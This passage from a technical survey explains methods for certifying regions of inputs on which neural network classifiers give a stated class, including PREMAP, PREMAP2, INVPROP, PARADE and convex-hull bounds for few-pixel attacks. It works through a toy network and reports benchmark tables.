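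The goal is to cover the preimage of a class, which is the set of inputs in a chosen domain that the network assigns to that class. The domain is usually a box, such as the allowed perturbations of an input or a range of states of a control system. An under-approximation is a set that provably lies inside the preimage.

Papers report two percentages. Coverage is the volume of the polytopes divided by the volume of the preimage. The certified share is the volume of the polytopes divided by the volume of the whole domain. If 60% of a domain receives class A and the polytopes fill 54% of the domain, the coverage is 90% and the certified share is 54%.

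### PREMAP step by step

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced an algorithm that builds such a union of polytopes. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the algorithm and named it PREMAP.

1. Compute linear lower bounds on all the margins over the domain. The inputs in the domain where every bound is positive form the first polytope.
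2. Draw random points in each piece of the domain. Count those that receive the right class and those that lie in the piece's polytope. The difference is an estimate of the safe volume that the polytope misses.
3. Take the piece with the largest missing volume and cut it in two, either halfway along one input's range or where an unstable neuron switches.
4. Compute new bounds on both halves, adjust them to enlarge the polytopes, and replace the old polytope with the two new ones. Go back to step 2 until the estimated coverage reaches a target or the run reaches its limit.

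The result is a union of polytopes that do not overlap. Each polytope has its own proof, so the union is valid whenever the run stops. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without the adjustment in step 4, a cut never reduces the certified volume.

In the toy network, the domain is the box of radius 1 around x0, where x1 runs from −1.5 to 0.5 and x2 from −1 to 1. As calculated earlier, the linear bound certifies 83% of this box without any cut.

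Now cut the box where z1 = 0, and keep the old bounds on z2. On the side where z1 is off, its ReLU is exactly zero and the bound becomes

2 − 0.375·(z2 + 2.5) = 1.0625 − 0.375·z2.

This is at least 0.5, because z2 is at most 1.5, so the whole side is safe. On the side where z1 is on, the bound is

2 − z1 − 0.375·(z2 + 2.5) = 1.0625 − 1.375·x1 − 0.625·x2.

It fails only in a small triangle at the corner (0.5, 1), with short sides of 0.18 and 0.4. The triangle has an area of 0.036 and the box has an area of 4, so the two polytopes certify 99.1% of the box. The triangle is on the side where z1 is on, so PREMAP cuts that side next, along z2 = 0. Neither new piece has an unstable neuron, so the bounds equal the true margins and three polytopes certify 100% of the box.

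In step 4, PREMAP adjusts the slopes of the lower lines. (The toy network needs no lower lines here, so it has no slopes to adjust.) A verifier usually tunes these slopes to raise the bound at its lowest point, but PREMAP tunes them to get as many sampled points as possible inside the polytope. The count of points inside changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so PREMAP scores each point with a smooth function of its smallest bound. The score is close to 1 well inside the polytope and close to 0 well outside.

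After a cut on a neuron, PREMAP can also add a multiple of that neuron's pre-activation to the bound. It picks the sign so that the added term is never positive on that side of the cut, which keeps the bound valid. A good multiple can reduce the errors that come from earlier layers.

### Cutting on an input or on a neuron

Cutting on an input would have worked better for the toy network. If we cut the box at x2 = 0, the ranges of both neurons shrink in both halves. The new bounds are then at least 1/6 everywhere, so two polytopes certify the whole box.

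Zhang and colleagues found the same on control networks with four to eight inputs. For balancing a pole on a cart, cuts on inputs reached 78% coverage with 3 polytopes, while cuts on neurons needed 106 to reach 75%. For keeping an aircraft in formation, input cuts used 2 polytopes and neuron cuts used 226. One input cut can make several neurons stable at once, whereas a neuron cut is only guaranteed to stabilize one.

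This advantage disappears on images. Halving the range of every pixel of an MNIST image once would give 2^784 boxes. PREMAP also chooses which input to cut by trying the cut on each one, which takes too much memory with hundreds of pixels. For images, it therefore cuts on neurons instead. The original rule picks the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly.

A first-layer neuron switches at a hyperplane, but the surface where a deeper neuron switches can bend, so cutting there may not produce two polytopes. Zhang and colleagues replace the surface with a hyperplane, using any linear function between the neuron's lower and upper bounds. The resulting polytopes are disjoint but not necessarily sound, because the margin bound for the off side assumes that the neuron outputs zero, and the neuron may be on for some inputs on that side. A safe rule is to keep only the inputs where the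 lower bound proves the neuron on or the upper bound proves it off, and to leave the strip in between uncertified.

### What is proved and what is estimated

With that precaution, the classifier provably assigns the stated class to every point in the union. Sampling affects which piece PREMAP cuts and how it sets the slopes, but a bad sample only makes the polytopes smaller than they could have been.

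The total volume of disjoint polytopes is the sum of their individual volumes. With two or three inputs, a program can compute each volume exactly from the polytope's corners, as with the toy network's triangle. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths in any number of dimensions. For a general polytope in many dimensions, exact computation takes too long, so PREMAP estimates the volume from the share of random points that fall inside.

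This matters when the claim to be verified is about the volume itself. Zhang and colleagues use PREMAP to verify statements such as "the network chooses this action on at least 90% of the domain". PREMAP confirmed one such statement about a collision-avoidance network in 5.6 seconds, with an estimated certified share of 90.8%. For the pole and for a lunar lander, the run stopped when the estimate reached 90.0%. Their proof that the method is sound uses the exact volume, but their algorithm uses the estimate. With 10,000 samples, the standard error at 90% would be 0.3 percentage points, so a result that barely reaches the threshold could be wrong.

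An estimate of 100% coverage needs the same care. In one test, each pixel of an MNIST image could change by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered all the allowed images, up to sampling error. This is strong evidence that adversarial images are rare among them, but it does not prove that there are none. If 10,000 random points all fall inside the polytopes, we can be 95% confident that the polytopes miss less than about 0.03% of the volume. To prove robustness, the program would also have to show that the bounds are positive throughout each piece.

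PREMAP has a clearer advantage when the network's prediction isn't the same across the whole domain. For one domain of the pole-balancing network, α,β-CROWN showed that the network doesn't always choose a given action. PREMAP found two polytopes that cover 94.9% of the states in which the network does choose that action.

The next table shows how quickly the task gets harder on images. Zhang and colleagues used an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons and a coverage target of 75%. For the patches, the pixels inside a rectangle could take any value and the rest of the image stayed fixed.

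| Allowed change | Polytopes | Estimated coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| Every pixel, by 0.07 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| Every pixel, by 0.08 | 290 | 75.1% | 218 s |
| Every pixel, by 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| 3×3 patch in the centre | 1 | 100% | 3 s |
| 4×4 patch in the centre | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |
| 7×7 patch in a corner | 7 | 86.1% | 6 s |
| 8×7 patch in a corner | 954 | 21.4% | 677 s |

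Adding one row of pixels can turn an easy case into one that PREMAP cannot finish. At a noise level of 0.09, the extra term for neuron cuts raised coverage far above the 16.5% reached without it.

### PREMAP2

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) present PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP that also handles convolutional networks in practice.

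One change is to pass the effect of a cut backwards as well as forwards through the network. In the toy network, the side with z1 on satisfies x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 must be at least −1, and since x1 is at most 0.5, x2 must be at least −0.5. On this smaller box z2 ranges from −2 to 1, where the old bounds were −2.5 and 1.5. The upper line for z2 moves closer to the ReLU, and the bound on the margin becomes

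(4 − 4·x1 − 2·x2) / 3.

This is positive everywhere on the box except at the corner (0.5, 1), where it is zero. A single neuron cut now certifies the whole box except that corner, and the triangle is gone.

PREMAP2 also chooses neurons differently. Björklund and colleagues tried ten scoring rules in random combinations and measured how fast each combination improved the coverage. The original rule, which divides the samples evenly, was associated with slower progress. The best rules estimate how much error a neuron's linear relaxation adds, and most of them also consider the neuron's influence on the output. In tests that removed one improvement at a time, the new scores mattered most, followed by shortcuts that settle some pieces without computing full bounds. The backward pass helped only a little because its running time offsets part of the gain, especially on convolutional networks.

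PREMAP can also run short of sample points, because it draws one large set at the start and each cut divides it. If it starts with 10,000 points, each piece has only about ten after ten even cuts. PREMAP2 draws new points when a piece has too few. If random points from the domain seldom land in the piece, it starts from a point inside, picks a random direction and moves to a random place along that line.

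To show how uncertain its volume estimates are, PREMAP2 resamples its points many times and reports the spread as a confidence interval. With 2,000 samples, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

Björklund and colleagues report that the gain on control tasks is at least tenfold. Their results for under-approximation are more mixed, as the next table shows. Both programs cut only on neurons and had a ten-minute limit.

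| Task | PREMAP: coverage | Time | PREMAP2: coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 91.5% | 0.94 s | 100% | 0.21 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90.5% | 3.9 s | 96.4% | 0.80 s |
| Lunar lander | 48.8% | 600 s | 75.0% | 30 s |
| Balancing a pole | 26.6% | 600 s | 77.6% | 21 s |
| Aircraft formation | 0% | 600 s | 46.5% | 596 s |

The speed-up is four to five times on the two easy tasks and at least twenty times on the lander and the pole. But neuron cuts are a poor choice for some of these networks. With input cuts, the original PREMAP reached 75% in 31 seconds on the pole and in 183 seconds on the aircraft formation, though on different hardware. For the formation task, choosing the right kind of cut mattered more than all of PREMAP2's improvements.

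The more important results are for images, where input cuts are not an option. Björklund and colleagues placed patches of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels at random positions on 32×32-pixel colour images. The program had ten minutes to cover 90% of the patches that leave the prediction correct. The next table gives the results for German traffic signs. A case is hard if at least one method had to make a cut. The last two rows are for a method by Boetius and colleagues that cuts only on inputs.

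| Method | Network | Finished, all cases | Finished, hard cases | Average time, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | Fully connected | 50% | 32% | 420 s |
| PREMAP | Convolutional | 36% | 30% | 425 s |
| PREMAP2 | Fully connected | 85% | 79% | 146 s |
| PREMAP2 | Convolutional | 70% | 68% | 221 s |
| Input cuts | Fully connected | 29% | 4% | 540 s |
| Input cuts | Convolutional | 13% | 5% | 531 s |

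PREMAP2 finished 2.5 times as many hard cases as PREMAP for the fully connected network and 2.3 times as many for the convolutional one. Björklund and colleagues call this a threefold increase. Convolutional networks remain harder because they have so many neurons. The first layer alone has 28,800, while all the hidden layers of the fully connected network have 900 in total. Patches near the centre of a traffic sign or a house number also took longer than patches near the edge.

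### Enclosing the unsafe inputs

Another way to find safe inputs is to enclose the unsafe ones. If a set provably contains every input in the domain that receives a rival class, the rest of the domain is safe. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that computes such enclosures, called over-approximations.

INVPROP uses the condition on the output to tighten the bounds inside the network. Two rounds of linear bounds certified the toy network's box of radius 1 in a similar way, since the second round covered only the strip where class B was still possible. INVPROP tightens the bounds in every layer at once, using a multiplier to include the output condition in each bound. A tighter bound in one layer can improve the bounds in earlier and later layers, so INVPROP repeats the calculation until the bounds stop improving.

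On a control problem with two state variables, Kotha and colleagues obtained enclosures more than 2,500 times tighter than those from earlier work, in less than half the time. The method also helps with ordinary robustness proofs, because a verifier only has to consider inputs that would be misclassified. α,β-CROWN now includes it.

A later version of INVPROP can also produce under-approximations, so it can be compared directly with PREMAP. On the car-parking task, INVPROP gave tighter enclosures and ran faster. On the formation task, Zhang and colleagues report that INVPROP covered 44% of the preimage in 361 seconds, while PREMAP covered 77% in 13 seconds. They attribute PREMAP's better coverage to how it chooses where to cut. The computation needed for INVPROP's repeated tightening also grows with the square of the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining INVPROP's bounds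 with PREMAP's cuts.

### Exact shares from boxes, and boxes that are only probably safe

If every piece is a box, the certified share can be computed without sampling. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) cuts the domain into boxes and computes a lower and an upper bound on the margin in each. A box is safe if its lower bound is positive and unsafe if its upper bound is negative. Any other box is undecided and is cut again. At any time, the total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that an input is safe, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold with certainty, and the inputs need not be uniformly distributed.

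However, a box counts only if all of it is safe. PREMAP can keep the safe part of a piece, and it can cut on neurons, which explains the large gap on traffic signs. The methods perform more similarly when there are few inputs. Björklund and colleagues tested both on a network with five inputs that predicts high income, to find the share of women for whom it makes that prediction. After ten minutes, the boxes placed the share between 46.4% and 55.4%. PREMAP2 placed it between 51.1% and 53.2% in about half a minute. But PREMAP2's two figures are averages of sampled estimates, with standard deviations between runs of 1.5 and 2.9 points, so its range is less certain than its width suggests.

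Other methods also give up proving that each box is safe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) labels random inputs by running the network, then trains decision trees to separate the safe inputs from the unsafe ones. Each leaf of a tree is a box. If a leaf contains only safe points, the program draws n new points inside it and keeps the box if they are all safe too.

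The number n follows from a short argument. Suppose that less than a share R of the box is safe. The chance that n independent points are all safe is then less than R^n. To keep this below δ, we need

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, 459 points are enough, regardless of how many inputs or neurons the network has. An earlier method, ε-ProVe, from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), extends the guarantee to all boxes at once. For 99% confidence that the guarantee holds for all of 100 boxes, its formula gives 916 points per box.

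The calculation assumes that the points are independent of the choice of box. Marzari and colleagues don't draw a new sample if a leaf already contains n safe training points. But the tree selected that leaf because its points were safe, so the guarantee is weaker for such leaves.

Even when the guarantee holds, up to 1% of each box may be unsafe, so these boxes are not certified regions. They are better suited to finding unsafe inputs than to proving there are none. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses similar boxes to locate states where a network wrongly declares a control system safe. It checks sampled states exactly, retrains the network on the violations, and uses a formal verifier for the final guarantee. Sampling is also not always faster. Boetius and colleagues report that their method compares favourably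 with ε-ProVe and gives bounds that hold with certainty.

### What "90% of patches are safe" is worth

A certified share of 90% guarantees nothing against an attacker who can choose the patch, because one bad patch in the other 10% is enough. It only limits how often an attacker who picks patches at random can succeed. Coverage of 90% doesn't give even that limit, because it is a share of the preimage, which contains only harmless patches. The remaining 10% of the preimage is harmless but unproved, and coverage doesn't measure how many patches are unsafe.

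In the two-input toy network, for example, 97% of the box of radius 1.5 around x0 is safe, and only two small triangles in its corners receive class B. An attacker can still change the prediction to B by moving both inputs as far as possible towards a right-hand corner.

With more dimensions, the unsafe share can become too small for sampling to detect. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a patch changes the prediction whenever the average of these numbers exceeds 0.8. A plain white patch then always changes the prediction, but fewer than one in a hundred million random patches do. A sample of 2,000 would almost certainly contain none, and the estimated safe share would be 100%. PREMAP2's confidence interval would not reveal the error, because resampling 2,000 safe points always gives 2,000 safe points. The polytopes would still exclude the white patch.

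Volume is also a poor guide to distance. When every pixel of an MNIST image may change, reducing the l∞ radius by 0.1% removes 54% of the box's volume, because each of the 784 sides becomes shorter. We therefore can't infer from a certified share of 75% how close the nearest adversarial image is, which could be anywhere from right beside the original image to just inside the edge of the box.

For accidents such as dirt or glare, the safe share of the domain can be the right measure if the distribution is realistic. Uniformly random patches look like coloured static, while a sticker or a sunbeam has similar colours throughout. Single-colour patches have zero volume among all 3×3 patches, so all of them could fail even if the safe share is 100%. PREMAP2 accepts weights, and Björklund and colleagues use them to favour patches about as bright as the rest of the image. However, weighting uniform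 samples can't account for a set of zero volume. For single-colour patches, it is better to use the three colour values as inputs and add a linear layer before the network to paint the patch. The domain then has three dimensions, and the share covers only single-colour patches.

Against a deliberate attacker, the polytopes are most useful for narrowing a complete verifier's search, as in *Clip-and-Verify*. The verifier only has to check the parts of the domain that the polytopes don't cover.

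## Fitting boxes and other shapes instead of balls

A single region can also cover more of the safe set if it doesn't have to be a ball, which extends the same distance in every direction. A box with unequal sides or a polyhedron can extend further in directions where the classifier is less sensitive.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how much room a ball can waste. Suppose the input is the origin and the margin over the only rival is

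10 − x1 − 9·x2.

If x1 may change by up to ε1 and x2 by up to ε2, the margin falls by at most ε1 + 9·ε2, so the box is safe as long as this sum is below 10. Safe squares can grow up to ε1 = ε2 = 1, which gives an area of 4. Allowing each input to reduce the margin by up to half gives the best rectangle, with ε1 = 5, ε2 ≈ 0.56 and an area of 11.1.

With n inputs, the box of largest volume divides the margin equally among the inputs, so its half-width for input j is the margin divided by n·|w_j|. The geometric mean of these half-widths is the half-width of the largest cube multiplied by the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the absolute weights to their geometric mean. This ratio is 1.67 in this example and is large whenever the weights are very uneven.

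The rectangle has more volume than the square but a smaller certified radius. The largest centred square inside the rectangle has a half-width of 0.56, so only the original square proves that the prediction cannot change when an attacker may alter both inputs by up to 0.8. A fitted box is more useful when the inputs vary by different amounts, or when someone wants to know which inputs the prediction depends on. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) gives another reason for using boxes. A classifier receives a sentence as a vector of numbers, and a small ball around that vector may contain no other valid sentence, whereas a box can have separate limits for every coordinate.

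### Optimising the side lengths

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, look for the centred box of largest volume around an input x0:

maximise log ε_1 + … + log ε_n

subject to f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ δ for every rival j and every x in the box.

Here δ is a small positive number that rules out ties. Maximising the sum of logarithms is equivalent to maximising the volume but numerically more stable. It also prevents any side from shrinking to zero, because that side's logarithm would then fall without limit.

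No program can check the constraint exactly for a large network, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a stronger one, in which a lower bound on the score of c must exceed an upper bound on the score of j by δ. This is safe but looser than bounding the margin directly. They bound each neuron by both linear relaxation and interval arithmetic and keep the tighter result.

These bounds are differentiable functions of the half-widths, so a program can improve all the sides together by gradient descent. It uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for each violated constraint and adjusts the weights of the penalties between rounds. The result may still violate a constraint slightly, so the program then shrinks every side by 1% at a time until all the constraints hold, which makes the box a certified region.

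The table compares the half-width of the largest certified cube with the geometric mean of the fitted half-widths. Both are averages over test images, with pixel values between −1 and 1. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Data and hidden layers | Plain training: cube | Fitted box | Ratio | Adversarial training: cube | Fitted box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 of 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
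| MNIST, 3 of 300 | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| MNIST, 3 of 500 | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.13 | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 of 1,024 | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 3 of 1,024 | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The volume grows by a factor of the ratio raised to the power of the number of pixels, so even the 5% gain on Fashion-MNIST multiplies the volume by about 10^17. The ratio better indicates how much further a typical pixel can move.

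Adversarial training raises the ratio on every data set. Liu and colleagues infer that robust networks rely on fewer pixels, which leaves the others free to vary. On one MNIST image, some half-widths for a robust network reach 0.4, although the attacks used in training changed each pixel by at most 0.1. In a network trained to tell 1s from 7s, the tightest limits are near the top of the image, where only a 7 has a horizontal stroke.

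The boxes also have similar shapes from one image to the next. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, the cosine similarity between the half-widths for two test images averages 0.996 and is never below 0.91. Random vectors with entries between 0 and 1 would average about 0.75. The shape found for one image is therefore a good starting point for another.

However, the shape of a fitted box depends on the verifier's bounds as well as on the classifier. In the toy network, the largest safe box centred on x0 is a square with half-width 1.25. With linear bounds, the largest box the verifier can certify has half-widths of 0.73 for x1 and 1.22 for x2, which makes x1 look much more fragile than x2. This happens because x2 cancels out of the linear bound on the margin.

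Requiring the box to be centred on x0 is another restriction. In the toy network, the room to the left of x0 is unlimited, but a centred box can extend only as far to the left as it does to the right.

### Regions that are proved to be misclassified

An attacker can also use the same techniques. A single adversarial example may stop working after a slight change in the image, so a whole region in which the network provably gives the wrong class is more useful. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, find such regions with an algorithm called PARADE. The condition is the usual one, except that c is now the wrong class the attacker wants.

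1. Run thousands of attacks on an image and draw the smallest box around the successful ones. This outer box usually contains correctly classified images too.
2. Compute a linear lower bound a·x + b on the margin of the wrong class over each rival, and take the bound with the lowest minimum over the box. If the minimum is not negative, stop and return the box.
3. Otherwise, shrink the box until the same linear bound reaches a chosen target, then go back to step 2.

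The shrinking step is a linear program whose variables are the lower and upper limits of each pixel. The signs of the coefficients in a determine the corner of the box where a·x + b is smallest, so the minimum is a linear function of the limits. The program maximizes the sum of the box's widths while keeping this minimum above the target.

Narrowing pixel j's range by one unit raises the minimum by |a_j|. The program therefore narrows the pixels with the largest |a_j| first, often fixing a few at a single value while leaving most of the others a wide range. A box with a fixed pixel has zero volume, so Dimitrov and colleagues measure a region's size by the number of different images it contains.

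A target of zero would certify the new box immediately, but it would usually remove too much of the box, because the linear bound comes from the larger box and the relaxation becomes more accurate as the box shrinks. For changes to pixel values, PARADE therefore starts with steps that remove only 1% of the shortfall and gradually takes larger ones. The algorithm returns only boxes that the verifier has certified, so the attacks and the shrinking rule affect only the size of the result.

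An optional last stage looks for a polyhedron between the certified inner box and the outer box. It starts from the outer box and cuts it with the half-spaces where the linear bounds on the margins are positive, moving each cut outwards if it would remove part of the inner box. These cuts soon stop making progress, so Dimitrov and colleagues add cuts that push unstable neurons towards one state. The process repeats until the verifier certifies the polyhedron.

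The toy network assigns class B to a small triangle in the upper right corner of the box of radius 1.5 around x0. The triangle's corners are (0.5, 1.5), (1, 1) and (1, 1.5). If the attacks reach all three, the outer box is the square where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from 1 to 1.5. The first neuron is on throughout this square and the second is off, so B's margin is x1 + x2 − 2, and its minimum is −0.5. Raising both lower limits by 0.25 brings the minimum to zero and leaves a square with half the triangle's area. Cutting the outer box along x1 + x2 = 2 instead leaves the whole triangle.

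The table shows the results for changes to pixel values. A target is an image together with a wrong class that the attacks could reach, and a region counts as a success if it contains more than 1,000 images. Each cell gives the number of successes, the median number of images in a region and the average time. For the polyhedra, the number of images is only an upper limit, taken from a box drawn around each one. The baseline moves all the sides of the outer box inwards by the same amount.

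| Network | Targets | Uniform shrinking | PARADE box | PARADE polyhedron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 53 | 41; 10^24; 272 s | 53; 10^121; 114 s | 53; < 10^191; 1,556 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 32 | 31; 10^339; 171 s | 32; 10^494; 74 s | 32; < 10^561; 141 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 29 | 15; 10^9; 1,933 s | 28; 10^137; 880 s | 28; < 10^173; 5,636 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 44 | 28; 10^360; 238 s | 44; 10^486; 113 s | 44; < 10^543; 264 s |
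| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 36 | 26; 10^380; 479 s | 36; 10^573; 404 s | 36; < 10^654; 610 s |

PARADE succeeded on 193 of the 194 targets, while uniform shrinking succeeded on 141 and took longer on every network. The largest network has about 62,000 neurons. A region can contain 10^573 CIFAR-10 images even if only about 1,900 of the 3,072 colour values in an image can vary, each between two levels.

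Dimitrov and colleagues also adapted Liu, Tomioka and Cevher's method to the same task. On a fully connected MNIST network with 84 targets, PARADE found 84 regions with a median size of 10^184, while the older method found 76 with a median of 10^46. Both took about 200 seconds. The older method follows gradients through the relaxation and can get stuck there, whereas PARADE solves a linear program with a fixed bound at each step. The size measure may also favour PARADE if it counts images, because a pixel with a very narrow range adds no more to the count than a fixed one.

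For rotations, scaling and similar transformations, the box has only three or four dimensions, one for each parameter. PARADE then maximises the logarithm of the volume, because fixing a parameter would lose too much. Across nine combinations of data, network and transformation, it succeeded on 356 of 392 targets, with average times from 6 to 25 minutes. A baseline that split the outer box into more pieces but didn't shrink them succeeded on 33.

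These geometric regions also show why a proof is better than a sample. Dimitrov and colleagues built 24 other regions with a method that only tests random points. On average, 95.5% of the points in them were misclassified. But in 14 of the 24 regions, most points in a small corner nearest the original image were classified correctly, and in nine of those 14, all of them were.

### Regions as explanations

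A certified region also gives a sufficient condition for a prediction. If a network classifies every patient whose measurements satisfy certain inequalities as "high risk", those inequalities are a reason for its answer. Many earlier methods look for a small set of features that, when held fixed, guarantee the class however the others change. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a local version, in which only a chosen subset of features may change, and only within a given radius. Another approach gives each feature an interval, which produces a box. None of these regions can describe a relationship between features, such as a risk that depends on age and cholesterol together.

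Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, allow the region to be any shape that a logical formula can describe. They take a point that the network assigns to class c and write two contradictory statements, one that the input equals this point and the other that the network assigns the input to a different class. A solver proves the contradiction and extracts a Craig interpolant from the proof. This is a formula that follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and uses only the variables they share, here the input features. The original point therefore satisfies the interpolant, and every input that satisfies it receives class c.

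The toy network gives an example of how such a formula can arise. With only the first neuron on, class B can tie or win only if x1 + x2 ≥ 2. At x0, x1 + x2 equals −0.5. One kind of interpolant stays close to this starting point and gives x1 + x2 ≤ −0.5. Its dual gives the weakest bound that still contradicts x1 + x2 ≥ 2, which is x1 + x2 < 2, a face of the true safe set.

The choice of interpolation algorithm matters just as much on real networks. The most conservative one Labbaf and colleagues tried never produced a region larger than the original point. The next table compares one of the more permissive ones with feature-based explanations, for a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features. A feature is "freed" if the explanation no longer fixes it at its original value.

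| Explanation | Features freed | Inequalities | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation from the point | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |
| Interpolation from the intervals | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 s |

Interpolating from the point was fastest, but the resulting regions and the interval boxes did not contain one another. Interpolating from an interval box always gave a strictly larger region.

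A formula with 51 inequalities is a valid certificate, but it is too hard to understand to be a good explanation. For one of the more cautious algorithms, removing every unnecessary inequality reduced the average from 51 to 3.8 but took 17 seconds per patient. On the larger networks, this reduction did not finish within the time limit. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, interpolation took about 10 seconds and usually gave 209 inequalities, though the most generous algorithm gave more than 67,000. The running time depends little on the number of inputs, since one solver call is enough, but it rises steeply with the number of layers. The solver is general-purpose and has no special techniques for neural networks.

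### When the attacker's set is not a box

So far the algorithm has chosen the shape. In other problems the attack determines the shape, and the verifier loses accuracy if it puts a box around that shape. For example, an attacker may be allowed to change any t pixels of an image by any amount. The allowed images then form an l0 ball, which is not convex. The smallest box around this ball contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same class.

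*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the convex hull of the l0 ball of radius t, which is the smallest convex set that contains the ball. Each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, so moving a pixel all the way to black or white counts as 1. The hull consists of the valid images for which these fractions add up to at most t, so it is the intersection of a box and a polytope shaped like an l1 ball.

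A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, and the minimum is easy to compute here. It is the function's value at the input minus the sum of the t largest reductions that changing a single pixel can produce. In an example from the paper, three pixels range from −1 to 1, the input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), t is 2, and a neuron computes 2·y1 − 3·y2 + 7·y3. Its value at the input is 3.95, and changing each pixel alone can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively.

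| Set | Reduction | Lower bound on the neuron | Lower bound on the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 | −1 |
| l1-like polytope alone | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 | −0.75 |
| Convex hull | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 | 0.05 |

The goal in the example is to prove that the output is never negative, and only the bounds over the convex hull do so.

The polytope does badly even though its volume is almost the same as the hull's, exceeding it by only 0.002% for 20 pixels and t = 2, according to the paper's formula. It does badly because it has long, thin corners that extend beyond the valid range of pixel values, and a linear function takes its minimum at a corner. In tests on sets of up to 200 pixels, the box gave better results than the polytope when t was above 4, despite its far larger volume.

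The new bounds are rarely enough to prove robustness when the attacker can choose from the whole image. Even for one changed pixel, they certified 94 of 97 robust images on one MNIST network but none on the largest MNIST network, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. They are more useful inside CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. CoVerD covers every choice of t pixels with larger sets of pixels and tries to certify each set. It used to allow every pixel in a set to change at once. With the new bounds, it can limit the number of changes to t, so it can certify larger sets and needs fewer of them. On the hardest benchmarks for each network, this made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

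A general polytope has no such simple formula, but a linear program can find the minimum. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) applies this to control systems, where the regions to verify often have slanted sides. The method computes a linear bound over the enclosing box as usual, then optimises that bound over the actual region. If the region is a union of polytopes, the method solves one linear program for each and keeps the worst value.

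In one benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a dock, and the verifier must prove that a function is negative throughout an octagonal region. Over the box enclosing the octagon, the function's upper bound reaches +23.1 at a corner outside the octagon. Over the octagon, the same bound never exceeds −0.82, which completes the proof. With the looser bound, *Clip-and-Verify* had to split the region five times. It also uses slanted constraints, but it handles them one at a time, which is only approximate when there are several.

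The gains are largest on the hardest regions. For a robot arm whose state space has 3,068 regions, *Clip-and-Verify* needed 36,372 branches and 103 seconds on the worst one. Adding the exact last step reduced this to 1,890 branches and 10.4 seconds. The total time for all regions on one processor fell by only 9%, from 9,701 to 8,806 seconds. Yarbrough and colleagues also report that their method on a single processor core was up to 6.1 times faster than α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor, but much of that speedup comes from verifying each region separately. On the robot arm, *Clip-and-Verify* working region by region was already 2.8 times faster, and the simplest version of *Fit-LRP* raised this to 3.3.

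The last step would work the same way for a classifier's margins over a polyhedron of images. But the systems in these tests have only four to eight inputs, so each linear program is tiny. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the method does not yet run on graphics processors.

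## Classifiers designed so that large safe regions can be read off

A verifier that fits a box or a polyhedron takes the trained network as given. Regularizers like Croce and colleagues' make the network easier to certify, while two designs from 2023 use classifiers whose structure already implies a large safe region. One assumes that the data of each class lie near a low-dimensional subspace, and the other assumes that only one class needs protection.

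### Robustness needs classes that fill little space

Several theorems show that in high dimensions every classifier has adversarial examples close to almost every input, assuming that the data of each class are spread fairly evenly over the input space. Yet people easily recognise slightly altered images. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, attribute this conflict to the assumption. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are far from evenly spread.

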